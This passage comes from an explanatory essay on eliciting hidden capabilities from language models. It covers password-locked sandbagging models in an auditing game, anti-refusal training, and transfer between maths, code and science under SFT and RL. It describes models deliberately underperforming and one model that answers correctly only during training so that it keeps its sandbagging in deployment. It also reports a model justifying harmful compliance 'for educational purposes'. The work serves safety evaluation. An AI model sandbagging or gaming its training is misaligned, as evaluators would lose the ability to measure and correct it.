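| Cedar | Science | Hacking | +17 points |
| Cedar | Science | Tic-tac-toe | +41 points |
| Oak | Reasoning | Reasoning | +7 points |
| Oak | Reasoning | Hacking | 0 |
| Oak | Hacking | Hacking | +36 points |

Oak's results show how narrow training can break the argument that fine-tuning bounds what prompts can reach. If the two-space layout is the best prompt, the shortfall after training on the reasoning demonstration is:

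shortfall = (41 − 64) + 36 = 13 points

Training on the hacking test itself beat the prompt by 23 points, as the argument predicts. But the transfer gap was 36 points, so the model trained on reasoning scored 13 points below what changing the indentation could achieve. The evaluators also beat that model without using the password. Before training any models, they had raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points with ordinary prompts, although the results of their prompting experiments were noisy.

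The failed transfer also misled the evaluators. After the prompting experiments, they put the probability that Oak was underperforming on the hacking test at 75%. They ran out of time to train models on tasks with tools, so they relied on copies of Oak they had trained on reasoning and programming. When neither copy improved at hacking, they lowered their estimate to 45% and classified Oak as honest. The researchers trained Oak on a hacking demonstration only after the exercise ended, when they already knew which models had locks.

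The same kind of test had helped with Cedar. The evaluators' estimate of the probability that it was underperforming at hacking rose from 25% to 91%, partly because of the gain from the science transcript. A large gain on an untrained task is hard to explain unless the model already had some of the ability. As Oak shows, the absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

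### Why Oak's reasoning gains didn't spread

Oak had room to improve on the reasoning test, even though its lock doesn't affect that test. It scored 80% with or without the two-space layout, while the original Llama 70B scored 88%. The team had given Oak some odd habits to confuse the evaluators, such as repeating all the options before answering a multiple-choice question. When the test asked it to put a list of words in alphabetical order, Oak often wrote out all the possible orders first. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised its score to 87%.

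Oak's trouble with reasoning had a different cause from its trouble with hacking, so correcting one did not reduce the other. An evaluator could still have seen Oak underperform on the training task and then improve with training, which would seem to satisfy Clymer's requirement that a model which underperforms on the test also underperforms in training.

This is easier to understand given that Oak's hacking failures involve badly formatted tool calls. A demonstration of how to solve a reasoning problem contains no tool calls, so it doesn't directly correct those errors. A demonstration of another task that uses tools might have worked better, because it would have shown Oak the right format.

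Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on the work, draw the same distinction between the two models. Training a model on a task where it was underperforming often improved its performance on other tasks, but training it on a task where it was already doing its best generally did not. They find this disappointing because they expect many of the tasks that matter to be difficult to train on directly. One question they leave for future research is how to train a model on tasks where it is already doing its best in a way that removes underperformance elsewhere.

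The problem can also arise without deliberate sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password lock has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, since in both cases some change to the prompt would improve the model's performance. An honest model might write bad tool calls because of the way an evaluator lists its tools. If the evaluator then fine-tuned it on problems without tools, the training could easily fail to correct the fault, as happened with Oak.

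### Gains in models with nothing to hide

A model that improves on a task it wasn't trained on wasn't necessarily underperforming on purpose. When the evaluators trained the ordinary Llama 8B on one programming transcript, its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose by 10 points, about as much as when they trained it on BIG-Bench Hard itself. Training on a BIG-Bench Hard transcript raised its programming score by 5.5 points. In most other cases, training on one task changed its score on another only slightly.

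Ordinary improvement could therefore account for some of Cedar's 17-point gain in hacking, but probably not most of it. Even training directly on a hacking demonstration raised Llama 8B's score by only 4 points and Llama 70B's by only 6.

This complication matters a great deal to someone trying to catch a sandbagging model, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. It matters less to someone who wants an upper bound on the model's ability, because they want to count any ability that fine-tuning brings out and ordinary prompts missed, whether or not the model was hiding it.

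The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, but on-distribution training on one hacking demonstration raised it by 36, a recovery share of 277%. A share so far above 100% means that the score with the password wasn't the model's ceiling.

Comparing Oak with the original model helps to explain the overshoot:

| Hacking score | Model | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Oak with the usual layout | |
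| 41% | Oak with the two-space layout | +13 points |
| 56% | The original Llama 70B | +15 points |
| 64% | Oak after one demonstration | +8 points |

The 15-point gap between the unlocked Oak and the original model looks like damage from the training that created the lock. Taylor and colleagues report that it was hard to fine-tune models without making them worse at tasks with tools. The last 8 points are close to the 6 that Llama 70B gained from the same demonstration, so they may be the benefit that any such model gets from a worked example. But the demonstration probably didn't act on these three things separately, because a correct tool call shows the model the right format whatever the reason for its mistakes.

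Taylor and colleagues note that the size of the gain could have misled the evaluators about how much Oak's lock was making it underperform. The same caution applies to recovery shares in other experiments with locked models. If creating the lock also damages the model, the score with the password understates the original ability, and an elicitation method can appear to recover everything while leaving some of that ability hidden. Comparing the locked model with the original, as in the table, is a useful check.

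If the original model's score is used as the ceiling, Oak's recovery share is (64 − 28) ÷ (56 − 28), or 129%, which is much easier to attribute to ordinary improvement. The reasoning demonstration recovers none of the hidden hacking ability on either measure.

### Training a model not to refuse

Evaluators without good demonstrations of a dangerous task might try anti-refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally decline. The training data doesn't have to include the evaluated task. Evaluators hope this training will also stop the model from holding back in less obvious ways.

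This worked in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues. They tested elicitation methods on locked models, using multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and programming problems. Some of the models were harder to unlock because of circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. On the programming problems, only ordinary fine-tuning and anti-refusal training recovered the hidden ability of these circuit-broken models. They therefore recommend anti-refusal training as the next best method when good demonstrations aren't available.

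The evaluators fine-tuned the two locked models, Cedar and Oak, on about 4,000 examples. Refusals soon fell almost to zero, but neither model got better at the tests, and most scores went down. The researchers tried other training settings after the exercise, with no more success.

Taylor and colleagues think the choice of training data explains the difference. Earlier researchers wanted to remove underperformance and didn't need to identify which models had it, so they often used harmful requests much closer to the tests. Such data makes an improvement more likely, but it can also raise the scores of honest models, which the evaluators were trying to avoid. The evaluators had also tried mixing ordinary transcripts into the anti-refusal data to prevent the loss of performance, but they stopped when this raised the honest Llama 8B's score by 9 points.

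If this explanation is correct, some of the earlier successes were closer to on-distribution training than the method's name suggests. For instance, requests for help making weapons closely resemble a test of knowledge about weapons, so success on that test wouldn't show that the method works on tests about unrelated subjects.

Taylor and colleagues haven't tested the explanation by moving the training data closer to the test in stages, and the two sets of experiments also used different locks. Cedar and Oak imitate a weaker model, which doesn't require refusing anything. A model can comply with a harmful request by answering at the level of Llama 8B, so learning to comply doesn't necessarily require it to give better answers. This may be why 4,000 examples of compliance didn't unlock Cedar, while a single good science answer did much to unlock it.

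The result is also a reason to be cautious about the "helpful-only" models that developers use in dangerous capability tests. An evaluator who sees refusals disappear could easily conclude that the elicitation has worked, and could have drawn the same conclusion from the refusal rates of Cedar and Oak.

### The same problems in a different context

The training and test sets can also differ in context, even when they cover the same subjects. For example, Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model might use easily checked answers as a cue that it is in training.

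Models that reason at length before answering create another such difference, especially if future models reason in ways that people can't follow or imitate. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested two ways around this. In one, the model wrote its own reasoning, and the researchers trained it to give a weaker model's answer after that reasoning. This made the model worse because the answer often didn't match the reasoning. When the researchers removed the mismatched examples, training no longer made the model meaningfully worse.

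The other approach was to leave the reasoning blank during training. This avoids the conflict, but the model then reasons in the test and not in training, and a model that could tell the difference might underperform only when it reasons. The researchers trained a model to do this, and fine-tuning with blank reasoning still removed the underperformance. They don't consider the result conclusive, because they had struggled to train any underperforming model that could withstand even crude methods, such as the pirate-style chat training.

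*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* provides stronger evidence that context matters. One team trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when its system prompt told it to. According to The Decoder, it did so up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to restore the model's performance with only weaker models and ten verified answers to train on. The first team knew in advance how the second would train the model and could prepare for it.

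The weakest supervisor was Llama 8B. Supervised fine-tuning on its answers recovered only 40% of the model's performance in Olympiad mathematics, much less than when reinforcement learning followed. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a model that could recognize from its context whether it was in training or in deployment. The Decoder reports these results for the combined method with Llama 8B as supervisor:

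| Subject | Recovery when the model couldn't tell training from deployment | Recovery when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 36% |
| Science | 99% | 60% |

The second model could defeat the training by answering correctly while being trained. This leaves the training little to correct, and the model can go back to giving wrong answers afterwards. In some runs, supervised fine-tuning reduced the underperformance and reinforcement learning then partly brought it back. The model had learned to answer correctly in training while keeping its ability to underperform in deployment.

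The subject matter was the same in both conditions, so an evaluator who checked only whether the training set covered the right subjects would have found nothing wrong with it. To rule out this kind of failure, the training would also have to match deployment in the system prompt, the format of the questions and any other clues in the context, which can be as small as the list indentation that Oak depended on.

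The Decoder notes that these experiments were limited to short, single-step tasks, and that the underperformance may have been shallow because narrow fine-tuning created it.

The failure also matters less for measuring a model's ability than for getting good work out of it. A model that solves Olympiad problems during training has shown that it can solve them, whatever it does later. An evaluator who can check the answers should therefore record scores from both training and the final test, and treat a large drop between them as a sign of hidden ability. Hidden ability is harder to detect this way if the only judge available is as weak as Llama 8B. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, the model usually learned to write wrong answers that its supervisor rated highly, and its real scores didn't improve.

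## Training on mathematics and testing on code and science

Researchers have also measured transfer in ordinary models, in which nobody has hidden an ability. They often train on mathematics alone, because a program can check the answers, and then test the model on programming, science and everyday instructions. In 2025, two groups reported that supervised fine-tuning transfers poorly to tasks outside the training set and that reinforcement learning transfers better. Later experiments showed that some of the poor transfer was due to training too briefly. An evaluator who sees no improvement on untrained tasks might therefore blame a narrow dataset when the run was too short.

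### A new rule for the same task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that can read images. One task was a card game in which the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. The other task was finding a route through a city, with moves given as compass directions ("northeast") in training and as turns ("slightly left") in the test.

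The researchers started with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, then either continued it or switched to reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation in each case. The table shows scores under the rule that the model had not trained on. For navigation, the score is the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
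|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the third row, supervised fine-tuning nearly destroyed an ability the model had already shown. The fine-tuned model scored 79.5 points lower than the model had scored with a plain prompt before fine-tuning, so its score could not serve as an upper bound on prompting. The rule never varied in training, like the instruction in Chapman's experiment with tweets, so the model did not need to learn that the rule could change.

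Reinforcement learning failed on the card game without the first supervised stage, because the original model's rambling output contained no usable answers to reward. It also couldn't repair a model after too much supervised fine-tuning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Chu and colleagues changed a rule within a task, whereas Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights that had only been through pretraining, and trained two copies on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy trained for one and a half passes on worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

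| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning transferred well to science and planning but made the model worse at programming and at following instructions. On LiveCodeBench, the supervised copy scored 7.8 points below the original model and 18.7 points below the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Both copies were trained on the same problems, so the narrow subject matter can't explain the difference between them.

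Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a wider set of reasoning models, most of them from other developers. All nine supervised models they list got worse on average at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. These models also differ in size, data and starting point, so the comparison between the two copies of Qwen3 is better evidence.

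One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour more than necessary. Huan and colleagues had both copies write a resignation email and checked how the original model would have ranked each token in the responses. The ranking had shifted for 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning copy's response and 158 in the supervised copy's. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for solving a hard problem but not for writing a resignation email.

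### A dip followed by a recovery

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models had not trained for long enough. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. Each solution included a reasoning trace, the long working in which a model tries ideas and checks them before it answers.

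After one epoch (one pass through the data), the results followed much the same pattern that Huan and colleagues found. MATH500 rose from 77.8% to 90.5%, but GPQA Diamond rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%, and IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, the LiveCodeBench score also fell.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model for eight epochs. Although the training data contained only mathematics, its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and reached 63.3% on GPQA Diamond. They give the starting score on GPQA Diamond as 44.1% in their main results and 41.8% elsewhere. The next table shows the model's scores during this longer training, averaged over three runs, so its last row differs slightly from the figures above. A step is one update of the weights, and 80 steps make an epoch.

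| Step | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average length of GPQA answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
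| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

All four scores fell at first and ended higher than they began, but they recovered at different speeds. At step 40, the model was 10 points better at mathematics than before training, but still slightly worse at science and far worse at following instructions. An evaluator with only mathematics questions would have thought the training was going well and could easily have stopped there.

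After one epoch, the GPQA Diamond score had risen by about 4 points, and further training on the same mathematics problems raised it by another 17. An evaluator who stopped after the first epoch might also have concluded, wrongly, that mathematics problems were too unlike science questions to bring out much more.

The dip and recovery also appeared when Ren and colleagues used demonstrations from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, and when they trained IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base. Google's Gemma3-27B-Base improved a great deal by the end but less steadily. Longer training doesn't always help. When they doubled the learning rate, never lowered it and trained for 16 epochs, scores eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

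### The transfer gap changes during training

In another run, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,480 programming problems, also with reasoning traces. Since LiveCodeBench is a programming test, this run is a rough stand-in for on-distribution training. Comparing it with the mathematics run gives an estimate of the transfer gap at each stage:

| Step | LiveCodeBench after mathematics training | LiveCodeBench after programming training | Transfer gap |
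|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.5 points |
| 40 | 38.6% | 16.2% | −22.4 points |
| 80 | 42.0% | 36.5% | −5.5 points |
| 160 | 48.2% | 56.6% | 8.4 points |
| 320 | 53.3% | 64.7% | 11.4 points |
| 640 | 54.5% | 66.9% | 12.4 points |

After one epoch, training on mathematics appeared to prepare a model better for a programming test than training on programming did. The gap between the two models settled at around 12 points only late in training. A transfer gap is therefore usable as evidence only once both models have stopped improving.

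The estimate is rough because there was only one programming run and a different model, QwQ-32B, wrote its solutions. Still, a final gap this large means that an evaluator with only mathematics problems would have underestimated the programming score that better-matched training could achieve, no matter how long they trained the model.

### Long answers as a sign of unfinished training

The model's answers got longer as its scores fell and shorter as they recovered. Its average answer on GPQA Diamond rose from 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at step 20, then fell to 9,000. The programming-trained model's answers on LiveCodeBench averaged 29,300 tokens at step 40, when its score was lowest. The test software cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many answers from early in training probably ended without a conclusion.

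The model seems to pick up the style of careful reasoning before it can use such reasoning to solve problems. In a geometry example from Ren and colleagues, the model at training step 40 derives an equation it can't solve, writes several times that it is stuck, and runs out of space without trying a simpler method. At step 640, it makes an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, finds the mistake by solving the problem a second way, and corrects it.

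Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how often models finish their answers. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32. One version scored 11.5% on GPQA after a single pass through 51,200 examples, although each question has four options and random guessing would score about 25%. A score that far below chance is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

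An evaluator can check for this without the untrained task's correct answers by counting how many responses reach a conclusion. If most don't, the low score is a reason to train for longer or allow longer answers before blaming the choice of subject.

### Repetition and the number of examples

Eight epochs give a model more updates than one epoch does, and they also show it each example eight times. Ren and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing three schedules of 640 steps each:

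| Distinct examples | Times seen | Examples per step | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

The second and third schedules used the same number of examples per step and the same amount of training overall. Repeating a small set gave a GPQA Diamond score 13.1 points higher than going once through a set eight times as large. If an evaluator had spent a fixed budget on collecting more problems and shown each to the model once, the larger dataset would have looked worse at bringing out the model's ability in science.

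The first two schedules show less about the value of breadth. Using eight times as many distinct problems raised the GPQA Diamond score by 3.4 points, but that run also processed eight times as many examples in total. The extra problems were all mathematics, so the comparison, unlike the FLAN experiments, doesn't test the effect of adding more kinds of task.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition had the same advantage on a more varied dataset of mathematics, programming, instructions and conversation. With 51,200 updates in each case, Qwen3-8B scored 21.6% on GPQA after one pass through 51,200 examples and 51.0% after 16 passes through 3,200. The second score is about twice what guessing would score, so the model must have been answering better as well as finishing more often.

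The mathematics-only runs are harder to interpret. Olmo3-7B's GPQA score rose from 3.0% after one pass through 6,400 solutions to 23.4% after 16 passes through 400. Since 23.4% is no better than guessing, most of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop training by tracking how often the model's top prediction matches the next token of a demonstration. Test scores stopped improving at about the point where the model predicted the demonstrations almost perfectly. Olmo3-7B took 16 to 32 epochs to reach this point. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached it sooner, and its average score then fell from 29.1% after 8 epochs to 12.4% after 128.

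A common alternative is to stop when the model gets worse at predicting demonstrations held out of training. That rule would have stopped training too early here, because test scores were still rising when those predictions began to get worse.

### What the demonstrations contain

Training for longer works only if the demonstrations are good enough. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples, training for eight epochs on each. Three contained the same mathematics problems with different solutions. The fourth contained problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target.

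| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with reasoning traces | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the traces | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Solutions from the NuminaMath collection | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown with reasoning traces | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The NuminaMath solutions are short, written by people and uneven in quality, and some skip steps. Training on them made the model worse even at mathematics, and its scores barely recovered later in the run. An evaluator could have trained on this collection for eight epochs and still wrongly concluded that mathematics problems don't help with programming.

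Countdown is much narrower than the mathematics problems and contains no programming or science, yet training on it improved all three scores, and by more than training on the mathematics solutions without traces. The model seems to have carried over the procedure in the traces, which is to try something, check it, and go back if it fails. Two datasets on the same subject can therefore transfer very differently, and a toy game can transfer better than a varied set of problems. Similarity of subject also predicted transfer poorly in the earlier experiment with pirate-style chat.

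Training with the traces also made the model refuse harmful requests less often. Before training, it fully complied with 20.0% of 300 such requests. After training on mathematics with traces, it complied with 53.7%, compared with 23.3% after training on the same solutions without traces. The model often began with a warning, produced a justification for helping, such as "for educational purposes", and then complied. Mathematics training can thus remove some of the refusals that lower a model's score on a dangerous task, even when the training data contains no harmful requests.

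### Models that copy only the length

Ren and colleagues also trained three smaller Qwen3 models on the mathematics traces. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, did not recover in the same way. After eight epochs, its score had fallen from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond, where its average answer grew from 3,800 tokens to 28,200. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space. It did improve on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 22.0% to 33.7%.

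The 14-billion-parameter model also wrote very long answers, but only for a time. Long answers therefore show that a model hasn't learned to use the traces, but not whether more training would help.

Model size wasn't the only thing that mattered. InternLM2.5-20B-Base has more weights than Qwen3-14B-Base but started out much worse at mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues think that a model needs enough knowledge of a subject before it can apply a general procedure to it. If so, evaluators can't assume that a training set that worked on one model will work equally well on another.

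### Reinforcement learning after the longer runs

Ren and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, with the same number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, it reached 63.3%, while the better of two reinforcement-learning runs reached 51.2%.

They don't conclude that supervised fine-tuning is generally better, and there is a good reason not to. Their better reinforcement-learning run scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, but Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with the same base model and their own mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning could probably have improved the model much more than it did in this run.

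Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another unfairness in the earlier comparisons. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning often gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse than that, but the difference shrank as they added solutions:

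- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning came close to it.
- With as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about equally well.
- With the same total and a mixture of sources, 90% from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, it did better.

An evaluator may not be able to copy the best of these recipes, since most of its data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. All the recipes used the same problems, so adding solutions widened the range of methods without adding any subjects. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods and found that larger sets covered more of the rare ones. On tests outside mathematics, models trained on the larger sets used rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

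They also proved a theorem about coverage for a one-layer transformer in an artificial setting. Each question has *K* valid methods, and a test question may require any one of them. If a method makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to use it almost without error. If it makes up 1/*K* or less, the model succeeds with it at most half the time. Reinforcement learning rewards every valid method, and the model succeeds with all of them. Real models are much more complicated, but the theorem shows how a training set can cover every question in an evaluation and still leave out methods the model needs to answer them.

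Other experiments in 2026 suggest that transfer between subjects depends on whose answers the model learns from. In *on-policy distillation*, the model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives it feedback on each token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that training on mathematics this way brought the student's performance in science and programming close to the teacher's when the two models had the same origin, but transferred much less well when they didn't. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own answers, transferred strongly between subjects in two smaller Qwen3 models. An evaluator who has a narrow set of problems and a way to check answers has good reason to try both methods and keep the higher score.

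### New skills or existing ability

Some of the gains from longer training may come from new skill, and there is no password score to serve as a ceiling. The demonstrations came from a larger model that was better at reasoning, and the smaller model may have learned from them how to check its work. Ren and colleagues themselves describe models acquiring reasoning patterns.

There is also evidence that the model already had much of what it needed. Countdown contains no science, so the facts the model used on GPQA Diamond must have come from pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out existing abilities. Their models scored higher on tests even as they got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, which may mean the models were growing more confident in their own ways of reasoning. The researchers also found that training on solutions with wrong final answers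 worked about as well as training on correct ones, which would be odd if the models were mainly learning mathematics from the solutions.

A more direct test would be to search for a prompt that gets the original model to reason as well as the trained one. Ren and colleagues gave no worked examples in their prompts, so their starting scores don't show how much better the original model could have done with them. Without that test, we can't tell whether the 63% on GPQA Diamond is close to what the original model could score with a good prompt or well above it.

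If the best prompt could have reached 60%, a one-epoch run that scored 46% would have understated the model's ability by 14 points. If no prompt could have passed 45%, the one-epoch score was already an upper bound, and the later gains were new learning. An evaluator who can't tell which is true and needs an estimate that errs on the high side should use the score from the longer run.

Scores from the bottom of the dip are too low in either case. At step 20, the model scored 29.3% on GPQA Diamond, while the original model scored 41.8% with an ordinary prompt. Comparing the two scores would have revealed the problem. By step 80, the trained model scored higher than the original, so the same comparison would not have revealed the problem, even though the trained model's score later rose another 17 points.

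## The same information given in a prompt and through training

The mathematics experiments left open whether training did better than a good prompt could have. Other researchers have compared the two by giving a model the same information either in its prompt or as training data. The trained model often does worse when the answer follows from the data but isn't stated there, which shouldn't happen if fine-tuning sets an upper bound on prompting.

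In-context learning is learning from text in the prompt. For example, a model might read the rules of an unfamiliar card game and then follow them. The learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on sentences that begin with her name can often answer correctly when asked who Daphne Barrington is. But when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it assigns her name no higher probability than a random name from the data.

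The dataset had 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model. For the last column, the researchers used the model without fine-tuning and put the fact in the prompt in its original order, along with three worked examples of the task.

| Order of the fact | Trained, question in the same order | Trained, question in reverse | Fact in the prompt, question in reverse |
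|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

Berglund and colleagues tried different model sizes, other training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse in terms of valid inverses. Reversing a fact can require changing the verb as well as swapping the two terms. For example, the inverse of "dogs are mammals" is "mammals include dogs", not "mammals are dogs".

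The likely cause is that language models learn by predicting what comes next. If the name always comes first, training teaches the model to produce the description from the name, but never the name from the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with training methods that hide words and have the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% for one model and 86.4% for another. Accuracy was 0% when training never hid the name the model would later have to produce. The models' internal activity also suggested that they store the two directions as separate facts.

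Facts learned in pretraining may have the same weakness. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They consider this result tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training data contained and because OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals.

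### A comparison with matched data

Berglund and colleagues' prompts contained only the relevant fact, while their fine-tuned models had to learn the whole dataset. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on each dataset and compared it with the original model given the same dataset in its prompt.

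Their largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones. The researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that the model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. Dogs became "gruds", for example, and mammals became "abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short documents in the style of an encyclopedia and tested three kinds of inference:

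| Kind of inference | What the documents state | What the model has to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony (warm-blooded) | Gruds are rony |
| Category inference | Only the larger category that something belongs to | Everything that follows from belonging to it |

The wrong options came from true statements about other things, so the model couldn't pick the right answer just by recognizing familiar phrases. For example, if "telk are zept" is true, one wrong option might be "gruds are zept". The researchers checked which option the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

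They also used three simpler datasets: Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and 69 syllogisms.

With the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model used longer prompts less effectively. The documents repeated many facts, so the prompt probably left out less than seven-eighths of the information. In any case, the prompted model had no more data than the fine-tuned one.

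The prompted model answered almost all of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, while the fine-tuned model got almost all of them wrong. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%, which is roughly what the model scored before fine-tuning and without the facts in its prompt. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to choose names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the question.

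Prompting also did much better on the simple syllogisms, but its lead was smaller on the comparisons. On the large dataset, prompting was somewhat better at recognizing rephrased facts and more clearly better at reversals and syllogisms. It had almost no advantage on category inferences, which were hard for both methods.

Too little training probably doesn't explain the failures on reversals. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model for 100,000 steps with ordinary next-word prediction, and it still got almost none of the reversed questions right.

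### When fine-tuning did generalize

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that birds include eagles, then tested on whether eagles are a type of bird. If it is also trained on the statement that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything.

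The fine-tuned model also did better than chance on the simple syllogisms, perhaps for a similar reason. After training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" just because the words often occur together. This shortcut gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a later study, supports the idea that association accounts for much of this success. The researchers trained small models from scratch on two versions of a similar dataset. The models handled reversals and other untrained inferences fairly well when related things shared many properties. They did worse when the researchers chose test questions and wrong answers that made such associations less useful.

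*Latent learning* also describes a test with codebooks, each of which lists a code symbol for every input symbol. The training data included the codebooks and messages encoded with them, but some entries never appeared in any message. The models could recite these entries, and could use them when the codebook was in the prompt. When it wasn't, they almost never used the entries correctly. A model can therefore fail to apply a rule from its training data even when it can recite the rule and has the skill to apply it.

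Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model. The larger model also got much worse at using the celebrity facts in its prompt when nonsense words replaced the names. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be why prompting had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons.

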